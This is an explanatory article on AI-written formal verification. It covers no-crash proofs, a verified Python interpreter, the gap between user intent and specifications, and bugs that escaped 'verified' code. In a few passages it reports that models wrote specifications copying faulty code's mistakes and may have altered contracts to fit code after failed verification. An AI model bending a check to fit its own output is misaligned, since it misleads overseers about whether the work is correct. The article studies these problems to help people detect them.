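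Claude had to study the code closely to write the proofs, and it might have found many of the same bugs just by reading the code. Code review did well in Anthropic's comparison of ways to find logic bugs, so these finds don't show that proof is the best way to look for bugs. But a reviewer who finds no more bugs doesn't know whether any are left, whereas an accepted proof shows that no input under 64 MB can crash the program in the modelled environment.

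If Claude had to patch a library before proving it, the proof applies only to the patched version, and users get no guarantee until the maintainers accept the patch and release it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic is releasing the proofs for programs that Claude didn't have to patch, the theorems that Claude failed to prove, and some trusted components that outsiders had not seen before. Anyone can recheck the released proofs. Because Claude failed to prove some theorems, the 239 entry points are the successes from a longer list, and a team can't use that number to estimate its chance of success with its own library.

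### Seven planted bugs in a Python interpreter

In the same study, Claude also wrote a new program from scratch, a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python. It then used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version of Python, behaves. The proof covers functional correctness as well as the absence of crashes.

A reported trial compared random testing and proof directly on the interpreter, using seven planted bugs. Random testing missed five, and the proof missed none.

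A made-up bug shows how this can happen. Suppose the interpreter stores whole numbers in 64-bit machine words whenever they fit. Dividing the most negative of these numbers by −1 gives a result one too large for a word. The interpreter must still return the right answer, because Python's integers have no maximum. Random tests that draw both numbers uniformly from all 64-bit values would hit this case on average once in 2^128 divisions. But Verus requires a proof that the result fits for every pair of numbers, and no such proof exists.

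Seven bugs are a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from the bugs such interpreters have, the 95% interval for the share that random testing misses would run from 29% to 96%. But these bugs were planted, so they reflect what the person or model planting them thought of, and a different choice could have made random testing look much better or much worse.

By the same statistics, the proof could miss up to 35% of bugs, but logic gives stronger evidence than the count. Any bug that makes the interpreter depart from the formal description makes the theorem false, and a sound verifier cannot accept a proof of a false theorem. So the proof was bound to catch all seven bugs if the description covered the behaviour they changed. It would have missed a bug in anything the description left out, such as memory use. The count also leaves out false alarms, since a harmless rewrite of the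 code can break a proof that somebody then has to repair.

### Why the interpreter still needed 1.7 million tests

After proving the interpreter correct, the researchers still compared it with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched for 99.95% of them and differed for roughly 850, which OpenNET reports were known edge cases.

The comparison was necessary because the proof shows only that the interpreter matches the formal description, not that the description matches Python. Python's official definition is a manual in English, and in practice programmers treat CPython's behavior as the standard. CPython is a large C program without a formal specification, so somebody had to write the description and could have made a mistake.

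Division again provides an example. In Python, `-7 // 2` gives −4 because Python rounds down, while the same division in Rust gives −3 because Rust rounds towards zero. If the description used Rust's rule, Verus would accept a proof that an interpreter returning −3 matched the description. Comparing the interpreter with CPython on a few thousand random programs would expose the mistake almost at once, since negative numbers are common and CPython doesn't depend on the description.

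Random testing suits this comparison, even though it did badly on the planted bugs, because a misunderstanding of the language tends to affect many programs. A slip in the code may affect only one pair of numbers, and the proof covers those slips.

Both can miss a rare misunderstanding. The comparison produced no unexplained disagreement in 1.7 million programs, if the researchers were right to set aside the 850 known cases. By the rule of three, that supports a disagreement rate below about 1 in 570,000, assuming the test programs were independent. The rate for real code could be higher, because people write longer programs and combine features in ways a generator may never produce.

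### What the no-crash theorems leave out

Each theorem covers only the calls that its harness makes. Lim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small invented library that opens a data stream, reads a chunk of it, and closes it. The read function should limit each request to the data that remains, but it mistakenly uses the stream's total size as the limit.

After a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, 24 remain. If it then requests another 40, the function compares 40 with 64 rather than with the 24 that remain, and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream. Any program that reads in chunks could trigger this bug. The fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, so it never triggers the bug, and a proof that the harness cannot crash is valid even though the bug exists.

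Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions. One input might mean "open, read 40, read 40, close", and another might make the calls in a different order. The harness skips any call that breaks the library's rules, such as a read before the stream is open, because a crash after such a call would be the caller's fault. A fuzzer could run this harness, and a proof about it covers every program that uses the library correctly.

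The harness must, however, have the right rules for the order of calls. If it forbids a legal order, it can hide bugs, as the old harness did, and if it allows an illegal one, the proof can fail on a correct library. Lim and colleagues had agents work out the rules from code and documentation, then checked the resulting harnesses by hand. They have released harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. These will be harder to prove, because a proof must cover call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. Their example is invented, so it doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries contain such a bug, but any harness that makes a single fixed sequence of calls could miss one.

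The modelled environment is also simpler than most real ones. It has a fixed amount of memory and only one thread, so the theorems don't apply when two parts of a program use a library at the same time and interfere with each other. Every program in it is statically linked, with all the library code in one file. Most installed programs load shared libraries when they start, and an update can replace one of those libraries without changing the program itself. The model also assumes that the hardware works as described.

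Most of the theorems don't establish that the output is correct, so a library can pass with logic bugs unless its harness checks for them. At least one proof in the study goes further. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. That theorem required a formal version of the standard, which no fuzz harness could have supplied.

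### What the proofs cost

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. The seL4 project produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that pace 180 million lines of proof would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the newer work's advantage, because the seL4 team wrote compact proofs of a much stronger property, while machine-written proofs need not be short. Even so, nobody would have attempted no-crash proofs for 239 programs by hand.

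Labour has become cheaper, but Lim and colleagues say the token cost of writing proofs must still fall before verification can be as routine as fuzzing. Tokens are the units of text by which model providers charge. Reusing proofs could save tokens, because many of the 239 programs contain the same C library functions, and a proof about a function could serve every program that calls it.

Maintenance adds more work, because a proof about machine code applies only to one exact file. When a maintainer changes a line of the library, or just switches to a newer compiler, the instructions change and the team needs a new proof. A fuzz harness keeps working after most such changes without modification. A project that releases every week would therefore need new proofs every week, or it would have only test evidence for its latest version.

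### From RISC-V to the processors people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Most use x86 processors, the usual kind in laptops and servers, or ARM processors, the usual kind in phones. A bug in the source code will often show up on all three, so a RISC-V proof is still useful evidence, but the x86 version could have a security flaw even if the proof is correct. For example, a `char` in C holds one byte. Compilers for x86 normally treat it as a number from −128 to 127, and compilers for RISC-V as a number from 0 to 255. Code that uses a `char` as a position in a 256-element table is therefore safe on RISC-V, but on x86 a byte above 127 becomes a negative position, and the program reads memory before the start of the table.

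Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports that the security company Zellic and its partner V12 built a model in Lean of how Linux runs an x86 program. They proved a security property of a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes this is the first published proof of its kind for an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and V12 started the work in mid-September 2026 and published their first results on 30 October.

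The x86 instruction set is much more complicated than RISC-V's, and glibc is more complicated than musl, the small C library in the RISC-V proofs. Before the first line of a simple C program runs, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. It also selects among several versions of common functions to suit the processor. The version of `strcmp` (a function that compares two pieces of text) selected on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions, including 4 jumps, for musl's version on RISC-V.

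Zellic's theorem specifies how every run that reaches the program's own code ends. It allows a crash during start-up but restricts what the program may do before crashing, such as what it may print. It also assumes that the processor behaves as a specific model describes, that Linux doesn't refuse the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. Like the RISC-V theorems, it covers one thread and a statically linked file, so although it applies to a common processor, it doesn't yet cover the way most people run their software.

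Google researchers extended such proofs to ARM processors in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the reference code for the encrypted messaging protocol Signal. The researchers' agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that a reader has to trust.

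| | Anthropic and Theorem | Zellic and V12 | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | RISC-V | x86 | ARM |
| Code | 123 libraries, through 239 fuzz harnesses | A complete program that uses glibc | libsignal, unmodified |
| Property | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | Every run that reaches the program's own code ends in a specified way | Secrecy and authentication of messages |
| Source of the specification | Existing fuzz tests | Written for the program | An agent guided by people |
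| Proof checker | Rocq | Lean | Lean |

The libsignal theorems cover more than the absence of crashes. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. No fuzz test could have served as the specification, because a program can leak its keys without crashing. People had to guide an agent in defining security for this protocol, and then approve the definition before the proving could begin.

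## How to check that the specification says what was meant

A person has to approve every specification, as with the definition of security for libsignal, because a proof checker cannot. The intent gap is the difference between what the user wants and what the specification or program expresses. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that this gap has become the main obstacle to reliable AI-written code.

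### Why no proof closes the intent gap

A proof shows that a program satisfies its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof remains valid, but the program may be wrong in any way the specification allows. A team that doubts a long specification can write a shorter one and prove that the long one implies it. This often helps, because people can judge a short specification more easily. However many layers the team adds, somebody still has to judge the top one against the user's wishes, which are not written down in any file.

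Users may not know in advance exactly what they want. Someone who asks for a list without duplicates may never have thought about the order of the result. So part of checking a specification is finding cases that make the user decide what the program should do.

The signer also has to read the formal statement, because it may be weaker than the prose description around it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, the code for around 38 of these papers doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

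A paper and its formal version can differ in details even when their main theorems match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's paper on the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version. One bound in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. The Lean version still proves the main theorem, but not the paper's stronger bound.

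### How specifications go wrong

Some errors start with an ambiguous request. Lahiri's example is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user expects 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number. Another expects 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. A formal contract must specify one of these results, and a model may write the contract without any notice that the request was ambiguous.

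Lahiri captures the second reading with two conditions. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. These conditions rule out 1, 2, 3, 4. But they allow 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither limits how often a number can appear in the result, so a contract can settle an ambiguity and still be too weak.

A contract that is too weak accepts wrong results. Suppose a program should return the numbers that two lists, `a` and `b`, have in common, without repeats. A model wrote a contract equivalent to this one, where `r` is the result:

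```
ensures forall x :: x in r ==> x in a && x in b
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
```

The contract requires that every number in the result be in both lists and that no number appear twice. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list meets both requirements whatever the inputs. Expert reviewers had labelled this faulty version "strong". Replacing the first `==>` ("implies") with `<==>` ("exactly when") fixes the contract, because every shared number must then be in the result.

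A statement can also be false as written. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Xena shows a plausible Lean version that quantifies over Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. With *a*, *b* and *c* all zero and *n* = 3, both sides of the equation are zero, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it. Likewise, nobody can prove that code meets a postcondition that no output can satisfy, so the team wastes time trying but gets no false assurance.

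An impossible assumption is dangerous because anything follows from it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example in which a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model made *x* a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if no input can meet the precondition in a program's contract, any program will pass verification against that contract.

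A contract can be right in everything it requires and still leave out a property that matters. WPA2, a Wi-Fi security standard, starts each connection with a four-message handshake in which the device and the access point agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, Stanford researchers published a proof that the handshake keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that the handshake could be attacked despite the proof.

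Their attack exploits the moment when the device starts using the key. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. The device installs the key when the third message arrives and begins counting packets. An attacker who blocks the device's reply causes the access point to send the third message again. The device then installs the same key a second time and restarts the count, so two packets *m*₁ and *m*₂ get the same stream *k*. The attacker records both encrypted packets and combines them:

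> (*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The stream has cancelled out, so an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other. The key stays secret, and the theorem from 2005 is still true, but the specification lacked a rule that a device must never use the same key with the same packet number twice.

Finally, a specification can faithfully describe a flawed design. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key that should take 2^128 steps to break would take 2^64. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. A proof that a program follows HAWK's published description would still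 be valid, because the attack works even on perfect implementations. Comparing the specification with that description would not have revealed the flaw, because the two would have agreed.

### Sound and complete specifications

Let *R* be the set of input–output pairs that the user would accept, and *S* the set that the specification accepts. Then:

Let *R* be the set of correct behaviours and *S* the set of behaviours the specification accepts. The specification is sound if *R* ⊆ *S*, so that it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if *S* ⊆ *R*, so that it accepts no incorrect behaviour.

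A faithful specification is both sound and complete, which means *S* = *R*. The faulty contract for common numbers is sound but incomplete. These definitions are Lahiri's. Some papers, including those on the two Verus benchmarks below, swap the two terms.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the possible errors with a version of binary search that must return the *first* position of the key, or −1 if the key is absent:

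| Error in the specification | Case that exposes it | Property it lacks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | Rejects the valid array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Soundness | The proof promises nothing for arrays with repeats |
| Precondition checks only the array's length | Accepts the unsorted array 3, 2, 3 | Completeness | A correct binary search cannot pass |
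| Postcondition doesn't allow −1 | Rejects −1 in a search for 24, which is absent | Soundness | A correct program cannot pass |
| Postcondition accepts any position of the key | Accepts position 3 in a search for 20, which first appears at position 1 | Completeness | A program that returns a later position passes |

The two errors that should worry a signer most are a precondition that excludes real inputs and a postcondition that allows wrong outputs, because a faulty program can pass under either. The other two errors usually show up as failed proofs. Whether a specification is faithful also depends on the user. The Dafny contract for binary search accepts any position of the key, so it suits a user who needs to find any copy, but not one who needs the first.

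Nobody can list all of *R*, but a team can estimate soundness and completeness from tests before any code exists. Lahiri's method starts with inputs and their correct outputs. The specification is sound on these tests if it accepts every input-output pair. To measure completeness, the team alters each correct output and calculates the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3. Both versions of the contract for common numbers accept it, but they treat altered outputs differently:

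| Altered output | What is wrong with it | Contract with `==>` | Contract with `<==>` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | 2 and 3 are missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2 | 3 is missing | Accepts | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 3 | 3 appears twice | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2, 3, 5 | 5 is in neither list | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 2 | Nothing, unless order matters | Accepts | Accepts |

The faulty contract scores 40% and the corrected one 80%. The corrected contract falls short of 100% only because it accepts 3, 2, which may be a valid answer. A score below 100% therefore doesn't prove a fault, but it is a reason to check the accepted outputs. The altered outputs also need to resemble real mistakes, because a score based only on absurd ones would be weak evidence about the contract.

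In the evaluation that Lahiri describes, automatic measurements of this kind found five problems that human reviewers had missed: three specifications that people had mislabelled and two inconsistent ones introduced by copy-and-paste errors.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues took their wrong outputs from programs people wrote for Codeforces, the programming-contest site that also supplied their 581 tasks. Participants there can "hack" a rival's solution by finding an input that breaks it, and each successful hack supplies a wrong output. The team also extended Verus to turn many specifications into runnable checks, because a verifier sometimes cannot determine whether a specification accepts a particular case.

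The best model in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, but would have scored 77% without the cases that a specification should reject. Newer models would probably do better. When asked for ordinary Python code instead, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 153 of the 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, so most of its failures did not come from misunderstanding the problem.

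Asking a model to review the specifications is a weaker check. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### What models write when the code is faulty

Many teams already have code and want a model to add the specification. If the code is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested whether this happens. They collected 1,403 C programs, 903 of them faulty, for 500 contest problems, and gave three models each program and its requirement without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote contracts and loop invariants, and the verifier Frama-C checked the programs against them.

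A specification that faulty code satisfies can be weak or misled. Suppose a binary search always returns −1. A weak contract omits the rule that a negative result means the key is absent. A misled contract requires the result to be −1, because that is what the code does. The table gives the results for the faulty programs:

| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Satisfied by the faulty code | Weak | Misled |
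|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 490 | 83 | 35 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 513 | 69 | 33 | 36 |
| Total | 1,730 | 185 | 74 | 111 |

Faulty code satisfied about 11% of the valid specifications. The models had copied the code's mistake into 60% of those, which was more common than specifying too little.

The 11% probably understates the danger, because the verifier had trouble proving anything about complicated programs. Faulty programs without branches or loops satisfied 29% of the valid specifications, while those with nested loops satisfied only about 1%. But the same set-up verified just 6 of 516 attempts on *correct* programs with nested loops, so most rejections of the faulty ones reveal little about the specifications. Faulty programs also failed verification against another 368 specifications that, in test runs, accepted at least 60% of the programs'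 wrong outputs. A stronger prover might have verified some of these programs.

Tests suggested that only a quarter of the attempts on faulty programs, 676 of 2,709, produced a faithful specification. Having the model work out the contract from the requirement alone before it saw the code raised the number only to 680. Adding rounds of revision, guided by the verifier's messages and a second model's judgement, raised it to 799, or 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the revisions than without them, perhaps because failed verifications led it to change the contract to fit the code.

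The models ran with their reasoning modes off, so these rates probably don't represent the best current systems. The labels are also approximate, because the automatic classification as weak, misled or faithful agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

### Tests that check the contract instead of the code

Dafny users can test a method's contract by calling the method and asserting the expected result after the call. Dafny reasons about the call using only the contract and ignores the method's body, so the assertion passes only if the contract guarantees it.

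For example, a test might search the array 2, 5, 7, 11, 13 for 12 and assert that the result is −1. The binary search program does return −1, but Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because the contract allows any negative number when the key is absent. Whether this is a fault depends on the callers. If they compare the result with −1, the contract should require −1.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) used such assertions on 110 small Dafny programs. Models received the code, a description and the tests, and had to add everything Dafny needed for a proof. Two models working together succeeded on 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts.

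The team then studied 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In seven, the method's body met its contract, and Dafny would have accepted the code if the tests had not exposed a missing or weak postcondition. One postcondition, for a search through an unsorted array, covered −1 and the valid positions but did not restrict results such as −2.

Ordinary assertions cannot show that a postcondition is too strong. In another version of the same search, the postcondition required the first position of the value, although any position would have fit the description. Faria and colleagues caught this with assertions that *should* fail. In the array 3, 2, 1, 3, a search for 3 may return position 0 or position 3, so Dafny should be unable to prove that it returns 0. If the proof succeeds, the postcondition is too strong.

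Of the contracts the models produced for the 110 programs, 106 were equivalent to an expert's. One had a postcondition that was too strong, and three had preconditions that allowed inputs the description had excluded. After the team added tests that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. The results are encouraging, but every program came with carefully prepared tests, which few real projects have. Generating more tests automatically can help. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, found that such tests exposed wrong contracts that their hand-written tests had missed.

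### Writing the contract before the code

If the contract is written before the program, it cannot copy the program's mistakes. The experiment by Wang, Chen and colleagues did not fully test this remedy. Working out the contract first brought only a small gain, but the models were given the faulty code before they finished the specification and could still change the contract to match it.

On correct programs, models that saw only the requirement and the function's signature wrote specifications that verified 9% of the time, compared with 18% for models that also saw the code. This is largely because loop invariants describe the loop, so a model needs to see the loop to write them. A team can avoid this problem by having one session write the contract from the requirement, a person approve it, and another session add the invariants with the code in view.

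Once approved, the contract must not change. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete the specifications of 303 C functions. The models kept the meaning of the preconditions and postconditions in 92% of cases. In the other 8%, they changed what a proof would establish.

### Asking the user about cases that matter

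Most users can judge an example even if they cannot review a formal contract. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, uses a model to generate several candidate programs and possible tests. It looks for inputs on which the candidates produce different outputs, then shows the user an input with a proposed output, which the user marks as right, wrong or undefined. TiCoder discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and keeps the approved tests for later use.

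The choice of input determines how much an answer reveals. Suppose three candidates for "remove duplicates" keep the first copy of each number, keep the last copy, or drop every repeated number. On [1, 2, 3] they all return the same list, so a question about that input would not help TiCoder choose among them. On [2, 2] the first two return [2] and the third returns an empty list. On [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] they return [1, 2, 3, 4], [1, 3, 2, 4] and [1, 3, 4] respectively, so this input distinguishes all three.

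In a controlled study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%, and the developers reported less mental effort. The study was small and used benchmark problems, where a few examples can settle most questions. A payroll system has many more cases, and its users would soon tire of answering questions about them.

TiCoder can generate questions only from differences between its candidates. If a model's output follows the less common reading one time in ten, ten independent candidates will all follow the common one about 35% of the time, and a user who meant the less common one will never see a question about it. Candidates from the same model are often less varied than independent ones would be. Using several models should help, though they may share a misreading.

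Disagreement can also reveal ambiguity in a specification before anyone writes code. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a method that has a model formalise the same requirement several times, then checks whether the versions are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the requirement has more than one plausible reading, and the user can decide what should happen in a case where the versions differ.

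### Proving that wrong programs fail

A team can also list programs that are obviously wrong and prove that the contract rules out each one. For binary search, the list might include a program that always returns −1 and one that always returns 0. One valid input on which a program's output breaks the postcondition is enough to rule it out. For example, an array containing only 5, with 5 as the key, rules out the program that always returns −1. The team needs such an input because a failed attempt to prove the program correct wouldn't show that the contract excludes it. This method resembles mutation testing, but it evaluates a contract instead of a test suite.

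The team should always find an input that meets the precondition, to show that the precondition can be satisfied, and an output that violates the postcondition, to show that the contract doesn't accept every output. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined automatic checks for both faults with tests on known right and wrong outputs and a comparison with a reference contract. Of the model-written Verus programs that the verifier had accepted, only 42.3% passed all these checks without a warning.

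A method was supposed to return the shortest list from a collection, but the generated contract required the result to have the right length without requiring it to come from the collection. If the shortest list contained a single number, a program could return a list containing only 9, even if that list wasn't in the collection. Testing the contract against a deliberately wrong program that returns a made-up list would have caught this.

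But such a list covers only mistakes that somebody has imagined. If the team that proved the WPA2 handshake secure had thought to include a device that installs its key twice, they would have seen that their specification allowed it.

### Can a readable specification make up for unreliable translation?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical prose into a formal language. In their example, a textbook defines *n* as the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *r* doesn't exist and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Deciding whether *r* exists, for any given equation, is harder than the halting problem.

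Lean may hide this difficulty. The equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has a solution, *x* = *n* and *y* = 0, so the textbook's *n* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so a translation that uses it gives *r* the value 1 and passes the checker.

Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a general procedure, so a person can still confirm that a particular translation is right. It also covers only part of the intent gap. No amount of computing power could show which reading of "remove duplicates" a user has in mind, because the phrase doesn't specify it. A system has to guess unless it asks the user.

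Bastounis and colleagues also give a practical example from Meta, which announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. For one book, Meta counted 56% of the target statements as translated, but a reader who went through those translations could not find one without a fatal error.

People can often check a specification by reading it, with less effort than reading the code would take. The contract for binary search has three lines, and a reviewer can judge them without following the loop. Xena reports that a Lean expert can typically tell without much trouble whether a formal statement matches the theorem in a paper.

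Long specifications are harder to check by reading. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relied on more than 10,000 lines of new code when Xena described it in November 2026. The statement of another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena reported no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that this statement is right is that somebody proved it, since a mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false. A proof offers less of this protection for software because the program, unlike the finite simple groups, is not fixed, and a model can change it until it satisfies a wrong specification.

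Short specifications can mislead readers too. The contract for common numbers had only two lines, and experts still mistook it for a strong one. A reviewer should therefore read the contract and also test it on altered outputs, and should keep it short by building on definitions that others have already checked.

Translating a specification back into English can help readers who don't know the formal language. In Amster, Baker and colleagues' *claimcheck* (2026), one model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares that description with the requirement. Withholding the requirement from the first model matters because a model that has seen it tends to read it into the specification. In one test, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the contract specified removing the last. The first model described the contract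 correctly, and the second flagged the mismatch.

Across four formal languages, this method scored 88% to 93%, where the score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it approved and the share of faulty ones it disputed. A single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal text, the method had almost no advantage over a single model with better instructions when the strongest judge was used. A user who reads the English description may still notice something that neither model was checking for.

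### Expected outputs have the same gap

Tests cannot settle what the user meant either, because someone has to decide the expected outputs. A tester who thinks "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy will write 1, 2, 3, 4 as the expected output for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. If the user wanted 1, 3, 4, that test passes the wrong program and contradicts the right specification. Lahiri treats an expected output as a specification for a single input.

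Reference contracts can be wrong too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues singled out 61 of their benchmark's 762 reference contracts for review and found probable defects in 36. When they restored a missing guarantee in one of them, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the corrected reference.

When a test and a contract disagree, either could be wrong. The team should show the user the input and both possible outputs, because a user who cannot read Dafny can still choose between, for example, [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4].

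## How to find what a "verified" label leaves unproved

A delivered program can fail even if its contract matches what the user meant and a checker accepts the proof. The proof may cover only part of the code or depend on a false assumption about the computer, and the word "verified" on a product page doesn't reveal either problem.

The verification boundary is the line between the code that a proof covers and the code that it does not. The trusted base is everything the proof takes for granted: the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (support code that manages memory and similar jobs while a program runs), the model of the hardware, and the axioms. A signer can locate both with five questions:

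| Question | Where to look | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Which code does the theorem cover? | The theorem and the build files | A module with no theorem |
| Which machine does the proof assume? | The number types and the processor model | Arithmetic that overflows |
| Which axioms does it use? | The list that the proof checker prints | A gap or a false assumption |
| Does everything compile from source? | A clean build on another computer | A proof that no build ever checks |
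| Does a second proof checker accept it? | The exported proof | A bug in the main checker |

How strictly to apply the five questions depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, so a signer who receives one should ask all five.

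### Which code the theorem covers

lean-zip is a Lean version of the compression library zlib. AI agents wrote the code and the proofs, in a project that Kim Morrison led, according to Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*. Its main theorem, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented in a lecture, amounts to this:

> For every byte array *d* of fewer than 2^30 bytes and every compression level *k*, decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = *d*.

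The theorem covers two functions, and only for compressed files that lean-zip itself produced. It doesn't describe how the library treats a damaged file or one that an attacker built. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, without compressing anything. Other theorems cover the compression format and its checksum, but none covers the module that opens ZIP archives and reads their headers.

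*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in spring 2026. A researcher removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't learn that the code was considered proved and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including gzip decompression and ZIP extraction. It also wrote 48 files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 fuzzing runs, it found no memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover.

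One was in the archive reader. A ZIP file's header gives the size of each compressed item, and the reader requested that much memory without checking it against the size of the file, so a 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes of content crashed the program. Even the researcher misjudged where the verified code ended, having described everything left in the stripped-down copy as verified, including the archive handling.

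The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To create an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* bytes plus 24 for bookkeeping. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program could then read a whole file into a 23-byte block of memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this bug, and a fix was pending when the researcher last updated the essay.

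The round-trip theorem is still true, because it is about functions in Lean's logic and assumes the runtime is correct. But users run the compiled program, and a crafted ZIP file could trigger the runtime bug through the archive reader. If the archive reader had compared the claimed size with the real one, it would have stopped both attacks.

The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors and found none in the proved code, but this tested only part of what the theorems cover. Lean, like safe Rust, prevents most memory errors even in code with no theorems. The fuzzing result is therefore good evidence for writing such a library in Lean, but weaker evidence about the round-trip theorem, which concerns the content of the output.

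An older experiment tested a proof's guarantee more directly. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, checked in Rocq, that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program does. In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr ran CompCert and several other compilers on random C programs and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs in all, and every mainstream compiler silently produced wrong code for some programs. They found bugs in CompCert's front end, which reads the source text and had no proof at the time, but none in its verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time. These tests checked for wrong output, which the proof rules out, so the result is stronger evidence than lean-zip's that a proof holds on real machines.

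### Thirteen flaws in two cryptographic libraries

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust cryptographic libraries that the messaging service Signal relies on. People, not models, wrote this code and its proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

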